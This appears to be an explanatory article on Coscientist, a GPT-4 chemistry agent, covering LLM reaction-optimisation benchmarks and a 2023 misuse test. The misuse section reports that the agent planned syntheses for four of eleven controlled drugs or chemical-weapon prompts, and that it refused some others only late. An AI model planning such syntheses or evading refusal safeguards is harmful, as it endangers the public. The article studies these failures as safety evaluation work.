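# Robert MacKnight on autonomous chemistry agents and dual-use biological AI

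## Who is Robert MacKnight, and what is Coscientist?

Robert MacKnight is a chemical engineer who helped build Coscientist, an AI system that plans chemistry experiments and runs them on laboratory robots. He did this work as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, in the research group of Gabe Gomes, an assistant professor of chemistry and chemical engineering. He also helped test Coscientist for misuse, and later wrote with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about the risks of AI in biology.

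*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), an April preprint, first described Coscientist, calling it only "the Agent". *Nature* published the fuller account, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), in December, by which time the system was called Coscientist. In May 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposed which abilities developers and governments should test first in biological AI models. It is one of two papers that MacKnight wrote with the Johns Hopkins centre. MacKnight was first author of *Rethinking chemical research in the age of large language models* (MacKnight, Boiko and colleagues, 2025), a June roadmap for using language models in chemistry. In September, *Pre-trained knowledge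 elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that picks each next experiment from a model fitted to the results so far.

*Robert MacKnight*, a profile from the Center for Computer-Assisted Synthesis, lists Bayesian optimisation of reaction conditions as MacKnight's research interest. The US National Science Foundation supported MacKnight's graduate studies through the centre. Smith (2025), in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, introduced MacKnight in June 2025 as a PhD student in chemical engineering, and the September preprint gives the same department as MacKnight's address.

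Smith's article is a joint interview, and in it Gomes and MacKnight mention that they have co-founded a consultancy for scientific evaluations of AI models. They declare the firm as a competing interest in the September preprint. This is worth knowing because in the same interview they call current methods of evaluating language models insufficient, and they now have a commercial stake in better ones. (They may well be right all the same.)

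MacKnight nearly always publishes with others, so the contribution statements are the best guide to who did what. For the 2023 preprint, Daniil Boiko, a fellow doctoral student, designed the computational pipeline and wrote most of its modules. MacKnight assisted with the pipeline and built the "Docs searcher", which searches equipment manuals. Boiko and MacKnight designed and ran the misuse test together, while Gomes supplied the concept and supervised. MacKnight took a larger role in the September 2025 preprint, developing the language-model method, running all the evaluations and building the accompanying web application.

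### Language models, agents and cloud labs

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or code in reply to a prompt. Coscientist runs on GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. An LLM on its own can draw only on its training and the prompt, and it sometimes presents a false statement as fact, which is called a hallucination. In chemistry that can be dangerous, because a model might recommend mixing two incompatible chemicals.

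Gomes and MacKnight told Smith that the remedy is to move the model from a "passive" environment, where it only answers questions, to an "active" one, where it can search the literature, query databases, run calculations or operate instruments. An LLM that uses tools in this way and chooses its own next steps towards a goal is an agent. The tools let it check its output, but they also let it act, so its mistakes can affect physical experiments.

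A cloud lab is a remotely controlled automated laboratory that runs experiments its customers submit as code. Carnegie Mellon alumni founded one such company, Emerald Cloud Lab, and its employee Ben Kline co-authored the *Nature* paper. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, the university planned to open its own cloud lab with Emerald in early 2024, equipped with more than 200 pieces of equipment.

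Coscientist began with that laboratory. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*, Gomes recalls worrying that chemists and biologists would not use $50 million of equipment if they had to write code to do so. The group had already tried using language models to solve this problem, without much success. When GPT-4 came out, Gomes saw that chemists might be able to instruct the cloud lab in plain English. The preprint is dated 11 April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4's release.

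### How Coscientist works

Coscientist's central module, the Planner, is a GPT-4 chat session with a fixed set of instructions. A scientist types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions". The Planner replies with some reasoning and one of four commands: GOOGLE, PYTHON, DOCUMENTATION or EXPERIMENT. Ordinary software carries out the command and puts the result back into the chat as though the user had typed it. The Planner then writes its next command.

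The GOOGLE command starts the Web searcher, a language model that turns the Planner's question into search queries and runs them through Google. In the preprint's version, the software takes the first ten results and drops any PDFs, and the Web searcher opens pages from the remaining results and compiles an answer. The Planner receives only that answer, so it doesn't have to process the pages.

PYTHON runs code, mostly to calculate quantities, without using a language model. The code runs inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment that protects the host computer if the Planner writes something harmful or strange. Error messages go back to the Planner along with results, so the Planner can correct its mistakes. In one exercise in the preprint, the Planner's code tried to use SymPy, a mathematics package that wasn't installed. After receiving the error message, the Planner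 rewrote the calculation in basic Python. The new code ran but didn't print the answer, so the Planner added a print instruction on the third attempt.

The DOCUMENTATION command starts MacKnight's module. The EXPERIMENT command comes last and sends the finished code to the laboratory hardware through its API (application programming interface, the set of commands one program uses to control another program or a machine). If there is no suitable hardware, EXPERIMENT produces a written procedure for a person to follow.

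The preprint's aspirin example shows the loop at its simplest. The Planner searched for the reaction and got back a summary listing salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, with sulfuric acid as the catalyst. It then wrote a short Python calculation for a target of 100 mg of aspirin, assuming that every molecule reacts, and obtained 76.67 mg of salicylic acid and 56.67 mg of acetic anhydride. Next, it used the DOCUMENTATION command to request a procedure. This order partly followed instructions from Boiko and colleagues, who had told the Planner to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate the quantities and only then perform the reaction, and to expect to need at least ten steps on average.

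### The documentation search

GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The data probably included a fair amount about common laboratory software, but it contained nothing about equipment released later, and GPT-4 had not learned the Symbolic Lab Language, the programming language customers use to write experiments for Emerald Cloud Lab. Without this information, a model tends to produce code that looks right but fails. MacKnight's module addresses this by finding the relevant part of the manual and giving it to the Planner.

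The Docs searcher uses embeddings to find passages in a manual whose meaning is close to that of the query. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes from a passage of text. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. This helps when the query and the manual use different terms for the same thing, where the older method of keyword search works poorly.

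The researchers used an OpenAI model called *ada* to compute an embedding for each of the 14 sections of the programming manual for the Opentrons OT-2, a robot that moves small volumes of liquid between the wells of plastic plates. When the Planner issued a DOCUMENTATION command, the software computed an embedding for the query with the same model and selected the sections with the nearest embeddings. The number of sections it passed on depended on their length, with a limit of 7,800 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text), so that everything relevant could go to the Planner in a single step.

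The retrieved pages are added to GPT-4's prompt, and it writes code from them much as a programmer works with the manual open. The method is easy to extend to a new machine because the model does not need retraining. However, the quality of the code is limited by the manual and by the search that picked the page.

Emerald Cloud Lab was a harder case because it had far more kinds of instrument and used the Symbolic Lab Language, which was new to GPT-4. The group first gave the Docs searcher Emerald's guide to all its experiment functions, and in every example they tried, it returned functions suited to the request. They then took the function for high-performance liquid chromatography (a technique that separates the components of a dissolved sample) and passed its full documentation through a second GPT-4 model, which condensed the text while keeping the exact code syntax. The Planner used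 this summary to write code in the Symbolic Lab Language. In a third exercise, they supplied a catalogue of 1,110 stock samples and showed that searching for a term such as "acetonitrile" returned the matching samples.

The chromatography code ran successfully at Emerald on a standard sample of caffeine, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, and the system didn't detect it. Boiko and colleagues took this as evidence that cloud labs need automated quality control. The search had produced valid code in an unfamiliar language, but Emerald's own software had chosen the remaining settings, including the column and solvents. They acknowledge that getting a good result would have taken further experiments.

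### The Suzuki and Sonogashira run

Before trying any chemistry, the group had Coscientist operate the OT-2 with coloured liquids. Prompts like "draw a blue diagonal" produced accurate patterns on a 96-well plate. In a harder exercise, the system had to work out which of three wells held red liquid, which held yellow and which held blue. It prepared small samples, requested light-absorption measurements and wrote code to find the wavelength each sample absorbed most strongly. It identified the colours correctly, but only after the researchers prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

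The main test used all the parts together on Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which drug makers rely on heavily. Both use a palladium catalyst to bond two carbon atoms, and both start from an aryl halide, a ring-shaped carbon compound carrying a halogen atom such as bromine or iodine. The Suzuki reaction couples it to a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction couples it to an alkyne, a compound with a carbon–carbon triple bond. The researchers loaded one plate with stock solutions of phenylboronic acid, phenylacetylene (the alkyne), several aryl halides, two catalysts and two bases, plus solvent. A second, empty plate for the mixtures sat on a heater-shaker, which they chose because Opentrons had released it after GPT-4's training data ended.

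Coscientist first searched the web for the two reactions, their conditions and the proportions of reagents they need. About half the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia, though the journals of the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry were also among its five most frequent sources.

In the run that the preprint describes, it then chose bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira, with triethylamine as the base and a palladium catalyst that it justified as more modern and efficient. In other runs, it sometimes chose *p*-nitroiodobenzene for its high reactivity and sometimes bromobenzene because it is less toxic than the iodine compounds. All of these choices are defensible. The most important pairing never varied, as Boiko and colleagues report that the system did not select phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction in any run. The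 plate held only a handful of compounds and both reactions are textbook material, so this tested whether the system could apply well-documented chemistry and gave it little scope to find anything new.

Coscientist then determined the volume of each solution and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used the wrong method name for the heater-shaker. Such a mistake is likely with a device the model had never encountered, and the documentation search exists to fix it. Coscientist issued a DOCUMENTATION command, retrieved the relevant part of the manual and corrected the program, which then ran. In *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, a National Science Foundation account, Stoughton reports that no one prompted the correction and that Coscientist designed the procedure in under four minutes. MacKnight told Stoughton, "For me, the 'eureka' moment was seeing it ask all the right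 questions."

The researchers used gas chromatography with mass spectrometry to check whether the reactions had worked. Gas chromatography separates a mixture by how long each component takes to pass through a heated column. Mass spectrometry then breaks up the molecules and weighs the pieces, which gives a pattern characteristic of each compound. The Suzuki mixture gave a signal at 9.53 minutes whose pattern matched biphenyl, the expected product. The Sonogashira mixture gave one at 12.92 minutes with the right molecular mass and a fragment pattern very close to that of a pure reference sample. Both target products had therefore formed, but these matches don't measure yield, so they don't show how good the procedure was by a working chemist's standards.

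The *Nature* paper states that "no human decision-making was involved", which seems a reasonable description of the stretch between the prompt and the finished reaction. People still carried the plates by hand, and Boiko oversaw the experiments and analysed the samples. People had also made the larger decisions beforehand: which two reactions to attempt, which compounds to put on the plate, and roughly what order the Planner should work in. The paper's abstract uses the term "(semi-)autonomous". Later systems have taken over some of those earlier decisions. Molecule.one, in *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, describes a 2026 project with OpenAI in which GPT-5.4 and the company's own Maria AI picked the research area, generated and rated the proposals, and ran the experiments in the company's laboratory.

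## How well do language models plan and optimise chemical experiments?

The Suzuki and Sonogashira run showed that Coscientist could make products using well-documented chemistry, but it showed little about how well language models choose experiments. MacKnight's papers test this by asking models to write out syntheses of known compounds and to find the best conditions for a reaction.

### Planning a synthesis

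In the *Nature* paper, Boiko and colleagues asked language models for detailed syntheses of seven common compounds and scored each answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a very detailed and accurate procedure, a 4 meant an accurate one without quantities, a 3 meant correct chemistry without the steps, and anything lower was a failure. They compared Coscientist's Web searcher, running on either GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, with models that had no internet access, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the open model Falcon-40B.

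With GPT-4, the Web searcher got the top score in every trial for paracetamol, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. Nitroaniline shows why looking things up helps. Adding the nitro group directly, as general chemical knowledge suggests, gives a mixture containing very little of the desired product. Without search, only the GPT-4 models avoided this mistake, and only occasionally.

Ibuprofen was harder. Every model without search got it wrong, and the GPT-4 searcher was the only system to reach a 3. But the searcher did worse than some of the models without search on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Boiko and colleagues suggest that this is because the compounds are common, and a model trained on many copies of a textbook preparation may gain little from a web page. They also acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. The test covered only seven compounds, and a different grader could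 change the result for any one of them.

### The optimisation game

Chemists rarely get the best yield on the first attempt, so they vary conditions such as the catalyst, base and solvent until the result is good enough. Every trial takes time and material. Boiko and colleagues made this search into a game for GPT-4, using two published datasets in which chemists had already measured the yield of every combination of conditions. One dataset covered Suzuki reactions and the other covered Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. GPT-4 chose a set of conditions and gave a chemical reason, the software looked up the yield, and GPT-4 chose again, for up to 20 choices in total. Twenty choices covered 5.2% of the possible combinations in the Suzuki game and 6.9% in the Buchwald–Hartwig game.

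They scored each choice by its normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) / (maximum yield − average yield)

A score of 1 means the best yield in the dataset, 0 means an average yield, and a negative score means a below-average yield. For example, if the average yield were 40% and the maximum were 90%, a choice that yielded 65% would score (65 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.5, and one that yielded 30% would score −0.2. The researchers also tracked the best score reached so far, which cannot fall.

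GPT-4's choices improved as the game went on. Its first guesses were better when the prompt included ten yields from random combinations, but it reached the same best score without them. GPT-3.5 produced very few results because it kept failing to write its choices in the required data format.

The comparison method was Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to predict the yield of every untested combination and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. A rule called an acquisition function then uses both to rank the combinations. It may rank one predicted at 60%, give or take 25 points, above one predicted at 65%, give or take 3 (again, invented numbers), because the less certain one could turn out much better.

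GPT-4 did better than the Bayesian method on both measures. The Bayesian method's normalised advantage stayed near zero. Boiko and colleagues caution that the two approaches may balance exploring uncertain options and exploiting good ones differently, so they consider the best score so far the fairer comparison. They also couldn't tell whether GPT-4's training data included the two datasets. If it did, they argue, the first guesses should have been better than they were. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 hadn't memorised the best rows, but a vaguer memory of which ligands did well would be harder to detect.

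Another problem with the scale is that zero is the average result of one random choice, whereas the optimiser is scored on the best of 20 tries. A fairer baseline would be the best of 20 random combinations, which MacKnight's 2025 study included.

### Six datasets and eighteen language models

For that study, MacKnight and colleagues tested 18 LLM set-ups, six each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1, o3 and GPT-5, and some differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each set-up ran 20 campaigns on each of six datasets, choosing 20 experiments per campaign, one at a time. The prompt listed every available option. After each result, the model received the full history and had to analyse the trends, form a hypothesis, explain its reasoning and recommend the next experiment.

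The Bayesian method had six versions, using three acquisition functions, each with and without molecular descriptors. Descriptors are calculated properties of the molecules. Without them, every chemical is only a label, so the method has no information about which ligands are alike. Descriptors supply some of that information, and an LLM gets much of it from the chemical's name.

The table shows the median, across the 20 campaigns, of the best result found in each. For the LLMs and the Bayesian versions, it gives the lowest and highest medians. The figures are percentage yields except in three datasets. The first Suzuki and the reductive amination datasets record conversion, the share of starting material that reacts. The Chan–Lam figure is a score that rises with the amount of desired product and falls with the amount of a by-product.

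| Dataset | Measurements | Random choice | LLMs (18) | Bayesian (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki, conversion | 960 | 100 | 87–100 | 100 |
| Suzuki, yield | 3,696 | 94 | 93–97 | 90–96 |
| Reductive amination | 768 | 99 | 97–100 | 73–100 |
| Amide coupling | 648 | 91 | 93–99 | 89–93 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 4,608 | 84 | 81–99 | 75–89 |
| Chan–Lam | 5,684 | 58 | 41–69 | 64–75 |

(The paper's abstract gives the smallest dataset as 768 experiments, but its methods section lists 648 for amide coupling: three acids, three amines and 72 sets of conditions.)

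MacKnight and colleagues conclude that leading LLMs matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on all five single-objective datasets. Their results support this, but three of the datasets left little room to improve on random choice, which reached 100% on Suzuki conversion, 99% on reductive amination and 94% on Suzuki yield. On reductive amination, Bayesian optimisation did about as well as the LLMs when it was given descriptors. Without them it reached only 73–76%, far worse than random choice, probably because it kept searching around poor early results.

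The LLMs were clearly ahead on the other two. In amide coupling, 16 of the 18 set-ups reached a median of 99%, compared with 93% for the best Bayesian version. In Buchwald–Hartwig, 11 of the 18 did better than the best Bayesian version, and three reached at least 98%, but GPT-5 reached only 83%, no better than random choice. MacKnight and colleagues could not explain why some models did so much better than others. Neither size nor release date accounted for the difference.

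Chan–Lam was the only dataset with two objectives: attaching one ring-shaped group to a nitrogen atom and avoiding attaching a second. All three Bayesian versions with descriptors scored 75, and the best LLM scored 69. Only one LLM set-up was significantly better than random choice. Many conditions also had several measurements that disagreed, and MacKnight and colleagues suspect the LLMs gave too much weight to a single good result. A Bayesian model handles such disagreement better because it calculates its uncertainty explicitly.

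Some LLMs also wasted part of their budget by proposing experiments they had already run, despite instructions not to. The Bayesian software rules out such repeats and costs almost nothing to run. A 20-experiment campaign cost about $0.16 with o3 and $2.14 with Claude Opus 4, but both sums are small compared with the cost of real experiments. MacKnight and colleagues recommend LLMs for well-studied reactions where the choices are between distinct chemicals and good conditions are rare. They recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous settings such as temperature, for several objectives at once and for unfamiliar chemistry.

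None of these baselines is a human chemist, so the group released Iron Mind, a website to collect human campaigns. People can play the same game there without writing code, record their reasons and appear on a leaderboard beside the algorithms. Two co-authors supplied examples on a small dataset of 96 reactions. Luke Baldwin, who drew on his laboratory experience with the reagents, reached a 100% yield on his fifth experiment. Jeffrey Ethier, who said he had no chemical intuition, reached it on his fourth. Two campaigns are too few to measure the value of expertise, but they show that an easy dataset can make a player look more skilled than they are.

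### Had the models seen the answers?

All six datasets come from published work, so they may have been in the models' training data. Good results could reflect memorisation rather than chemical judgement. This is a serious concern for Buchwald–Hartwig, where the LLMs did well on data that has been available to researchers since 2018.

MacKnight and colleagues answer mainly by pointing to the amide-coupling dataset, which they consider too recent to be in the training data. But the preprint behind the dataset has an identifier from 2024, and most of the models came out in 2025, so some of them could have been trained on it. Amide coupling is also, as the paper notes, a mainstay of medicinal chemistry, so a model could do well just by knowing which coupling reagents usually work. That would be real chemical knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the model can handle new chemistry.

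They also reran the Chan–Lam test with the full Chan–Lam paper in the prompt. Several models improved, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then did better than Bayesian methods under the strictest scoring. So LLMs can use relevant literature when they have it. But the result also shows how much reading about a dataset can improve a model's score on it, which is the concern behind the objection.

A more direct check is to hide the chemistry, as Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They gave five newer LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same optimisation problems in three forms. The first prompt gave the full chemical names and properties. The second kept the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed the chemistry and asked the model to optimise an unknown function of cars,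 trees and animals.

The models often did about as well with labels as with names, which suggests they were using the chemical properties rather than recalling results. Compared with the cars and trees, full chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. It sometimes hurt performance. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, for example, consistently avoided the best ligand.

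However, Akke and colleagues found strong signs that models had memorised a dataset of perovskites (a family of crystalline materials), and dropped it. They also chose other reactions over the Suzuki because the models seemed to know it well. Suzuki reactions make up two of the six datasets in MacKnight's study. LLMs did best on two of the remaining datasets, one of solar-cell materials and one of short peptides, but no LLM set-up matched the best statistical method on average. This result is less favourable to LLMs than MacKnight's, and it comes from newer models. Part of the reason may be that, for each dataset, Akke and colleagues compared the LLMs with the best-performing version of a statistical model suited to the problem.

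Another remedy, which Gomes and MacKnight proposed in their interview with Smith, is to test models on information that became available after their training. *RxnOptBench* (2026) comes close to this by drawing its questions from 552 tables of reaction conditions in papers published in 2025. This reduces the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it, because models released in 2026 may have been trained on some of those papers. For each question, the model has to pick the set of conditions that worked best. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 36.8% of the time, the highest rate among 12 models, against 17.8% for random guessing. When only one component varied, it was right 48.6% of the time, against 36.5% for guessing. Models trained specially for chemistry did little better than chance at choosing full sets of conditions. The leading models have a modest advantage over guessing when the chemistry is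 recent and they get only one try.

### Do language models explore?

MacKnight and colleagues also wanted to know how the methods searched, so they measured the variety of the choices in each campaign with Shannon entropy. Take one component, such as the ligand, with *n* options, and let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the share of experiments that used each option. Then

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ) / log₂ *n*

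and the campaign's score is the average of *H* over all the components. Suppose there are four ligands and 20 experiments. Using each ligand five times gives an *H* of 1, using two of them ten times each gives 0.5, and using the same one throughout gives 0.

On most datasets, the LLMs tried a wider range of options than the Bayesian methods, as measured by entropy, and found conditions that were as good or better. MacKnight and colleagues take this to mean that chemical knowledge lets a model explore widely without wasting experiments.

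Akke and colleagues found almost the opposite. The LLMs stuck close to combinations they had already tried and avoided the ones about which the statistical model was most uncertain. The LLMs mentioned exploration in their written reasoning 92% of the time, but for those without a statistical tool, stating a stronger intention to explore was only weakly correlated with exploring more.

The two findings may be compatible, because they are based on different measures. Entropy measures how evenly a campaign uses the options for each component. A model could change only one component at a time and still use many ligands and solvents over 20 experiments, which would give high entropy. Entropy can't distinguish this from a search that reaches unfamiliar combinations, so high entropy is weak evidence that LLMs explore better than Bayesian methods.

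Akke and colleagues traced the problem to the list of past results in the prompt. When they removed the list and let the model learn from the data only through a statistical tool, its choices became about as exploratory as those of a standard Bayesian method. This change had mixed effects on the final results, and simply adding the tool did not reliably improve them either.

### Tools, hallucination and the agents of 2026

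MacKnight has argued for giving models tools since Coscientist. In the June 2025 roadmap, MacKnight and colleagues again favour this "active" use over relying on training alone. Tools reduce hallucination because the model can base its answer on something outside itself, such as a published procedure, a database entry or a calculation. The ibuprofen result is a small example. But the model still has to choose a good source and read it correctly, and search can also make an answer worse, as the lower scores for ethyl acetate and benzoic acid show.

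Gomes and MacKnight told Smith that chemistry needs such safeguards more than most fields because a wrong synthesis can be dangerous and general models handle chemistry's technical languages poorly. They said chemistry also needs exact numbers, and a small mistake in writing a molecule's structure can change the result completely. Chemists combine text with structures, spectra and measurements, whereas most LLMs worked mainly with text. They therefore want evaluations to check whether a model picks the right tools in a sensible order and adapts when one fails, with expert judgement alongside the automatic scores.

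Later work largely supports the case for tools. Hocky and White (2026), in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language*, point out that an LLM doesn't need to be good at arithmetic if it can write code that does it correctly. They also report that models can now read images and check their own reasoning, which reduces two of the weaknesses MacKnight lists. Models still hallucinate, and Hocky and White describe automated laboratory research as still limited to a few examples.

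Agents for computational chemistry are more advanced, perhaps because a failed calculation is cheaper than a failed experiment. In *Chemistry World*, Robinson describes systems such as El Agente and Dreams, which divide a calculation among specialised agents. In Dreams, one agent checks whether the results are accurate enough, and a shared record helps prevent hallucinations. Venkat Viswanathan, who leads the Dreams team, told Robinson that a language model may be right 99% of the time, but that the other 1% is unacceptable in science.

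MacKnight's optimisation study relied on experimental results that chemists already had. MacKnight and colleagues say the crucial next step is to try LLMs in real campaigns where nobody knows the best conditions beforehand. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites one such campaign, a February 2026 project that used a GPT-5-driven autonomous laboratory to optimise the cost and output of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells.

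## What did the 2023 test of Coscientist's misuse risk find?

Anyone who can ask Coscientist for aspirin can also ask it for an illegal drug or a chemical weapon. This is an example of dual use, where the same knowledge or tool can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues mention software that predicts how toxic a molecule is to cells, which helps drug developers discard dangerous candidates but could also be used to look for new poisons.

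Someone using a chatbot that only answers questions still has to judge the answer, work out the quantities, operate the equipment and deal with whatever goes wrong. An agent can take over some of those steps. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) describes agents that collect papers, plan syntheses and connect to automated laboratories. The laboratory connection changes the risk most, because a system that can plan a reaction and run it on a robot, as Coscientist did, could reduce the skill that a harmful experiment requires, although someone would still have to supply the materials.

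### The 11 prompts

For the safety study, Boiko and MacKnight took compounds from Schedules I and II of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which cover the drugs it controls most tightly, and from a list of known chemical weapon agents. They gave the system a compound's common name, systematic chemical name, registry number or SMILES string (a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure), and recorded whether it went on to research and plan a synthesis. The study stopped before any synthesis.

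Coscientist produced a synthesis plan for four of the 11 prompts (36%) and then tried to look up documentation for carrying it out. It refused the other seven. It immediately refused two that used the common names "heroin" and "mustard gas", and refused the remaining five only after searching the web.

Boiko and colleagues called the 36% alarming, but the late refusals worried them more. In one case, the system began its research as usual and stopped only when the results showed that the synthesis involved a controlled substance. None of Coscientist's modules screened requests for dangerous compounds, so the refusals presumably came from GPT-4's own training. The five late refusals also depended on what a search returned. Boiko and colleagues thought a determined user could get around such refusals.

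Boiko and colleagues also expected the system to catch known substances more reliably than new ones. The model can recognise a known chemical weapon by its familiar name or from web pages that describe it as a weapon, but it would have to work out the danger of a new compound from its structure alone. They thought this would be especially hard for complex protein toxins. The argument is convincing, but the study didn't test it, because every compound came from a list of known substances.

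### How much can 11 prompts show?

The study is good evidence that Coscientist's refusals were unreliable. One plan for a substance it should have refused would have been enough to show that, and there were four. It is poor evidence about how often they failed. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

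Here *p* is 4/11, *n* is 11, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 15% to 65%. This understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample and the researchers chose the prompts by hand. The system's answers also varied from run to run, so repeating the same 11 prompts might have given a different count.

The 36% also combines results for drugs and chemical weapons, though a failure involving weapons could do far more harm. Both immediate refusals involved well-known common names, which suggests that the wording of a prompt mattered, but 11 prompts split among four ways of identifying a compound are too few to establish this.

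A bigger gap is that nobody checked whether the four plans would work. Making the compounds would have been indefensible, but chemists could have graded the plans on paper, as the group later did for seven ordinary compounds in *Nature*. Some of the plans may well have been wrong, since elsewhere in the preprint the system planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame and left a methyl group out of the product.

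The study also lacked a comparison with ordinary web search. Coscientist got much of its chemistry from Google, so a person with a browser might have found the same pages. The researchers tested whether the system would refuse requests, but measuring the added risk would have required estimating uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had.

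### What the authors recommended

Boiko and colleagues made four recommendations. Probably the most useful is to have people review and approve potentially sensitive experiments, with specialists overseeing what the system does in the physical world, because a reviewer can stop an experiment even when the model has not flagged a problem. But someone still has to decide which experiments to review, and an experiment with a harmful new compound might not look sensitive.

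To address that problem, they proposed a separate machine-learning model to check structures for potential harm before the language model received them. Such a filter could in principle catch a compound that nobody has written about. But it would have to predict which molecules are harmful, and the authors had just warned that people could misuse models that make such predictions.

They asked developers to keep the system's data sources reliable and up to date. This mainly helps get the chemistry right, but it also matters for safety when refusals depend on search results. Finally, they recommended encryption and access control to protect the system from tampering and unauthorised use.

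They also called on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to do everything possible to make their language models safe, and asked physical scientists to help the companies. This made sense for a university group that had built its system on GPT-4 and had no control over how OpenAI trained it.

Boiko and colleagues' other safeguard was the laboratory itself. They argued that a fully monitored cloud lab is safer than a machine that someone connects to remotely, because the major cloud lab companies screen and monitor what their customers do. The operator can then block an experiment even if the language model has not refused the request. This seems right, but the study provides no evidence for it, since no prompt reached a laboratory. The group had also worked closely with one such company, Emerald. Monitoring also would not stop someone from carrying out a plan by hand, and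 Coscientist could write procedures for people as well as code for robots.

### Withholding the code

The safety study is much less prominent in the *Nature* paper than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract mentions the safety implications and measures to prevent misuse, but the *Nature* abstract mentions neither. The main text has a general paragraph on dual use, which refers readers to a "brief dual-use study" in the supplement.

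The policy on releasing the code became stricter. In April 2023, the group said it was withholding data, code and prompts until later versions of the work because of safety concerns. By December, Boiko and colleagues promised full release only after the US had developed regulations for AI and its scientific applications. They didn't specify which rules would be enough. In the meantime, they published examples of the experiments and a simpler implementation, which they warned might not produce the same results. The journal's reviewers could use the system through a web application to check the paper's statements.

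The case for withholding the prompts and code is that release is irreversible. The group's system could operate laboratory equipment, and in their own test it sometimes planned syntheses it should have refused. The prompts and code would have saved a malicious user some work. Waiting did little harm by comparison, since other chemists could still learn the method from the paper and the simpler version.

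There was also a strong case for openness. Other researchers could not rerun the 11 prompts on the same system, try a larger set or find out whether a proposed safeguard would have stopped the four failures. Giving reviewers access helps establish that the system worked as described, but it doesn't replace independent replication. Gomes told Carnegie Mellon University that letting scientists use automated laboratories in natural language would "open the field to many more people", but withholding the system limits how much those people benefit.

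The group's own statement weakens the case for withholding the code. They wrote that others could reproduce the outcomes with agent frameworks already under active development, and cited ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that another team had built independently. If so, a capable malicious user could have built something similar, and keeping the code private mainly stopped less skilled people from copying it. That still had some value, because an agent would help less skilled people most. On balance, withholding the code was a reasonable precaution in 2023, but sharing the full system with vetted safety researchers would have been better than leaving everyone to wait for unspecified regulations.

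The group does not appear to have released the full code since. Scripps AI Enablement's *Coscientist (CMU)*, an entry in a catalogue of scientific AI systems, lists the code as available on request, but it cites the original paper's supplement and so may be out of date.

### Chemical safeguards in current models

The 36% figure is for one agent running on GPT-4 in early 2023. Current models know far more chemistry, and their developers have added protections that Coscientist lacked, so the figure can't be used to estimate whether theirs would be higher or lower.

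Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers one model released with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, a judgement it calls conservative because it is hard to be sure. Anthropic's protections include classifiers that check exchanges in real time, rewards for people who report weaknesses, rapid responses to newly discovered ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible".

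These extra layers matter because a model's own refusals do not improve with every release. In Anthropic's general safety tests, which cover much more than chemistry, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, lists chemistry among the areas where the model is capable enough to be dangerously misused. When the safeguards flag a query, a less capable model often answers it instead. Life science researchers can apply for fuller access.

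Anthropic also asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, mostly using an earlier version without the usual safeguards. This comes closer to measuring uplift than the 2023 study did. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. With only three chemists and such wide disagreement, an average would mean very little. Across biology and chemistry, reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and to work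 with third parties on independent risk assessments.

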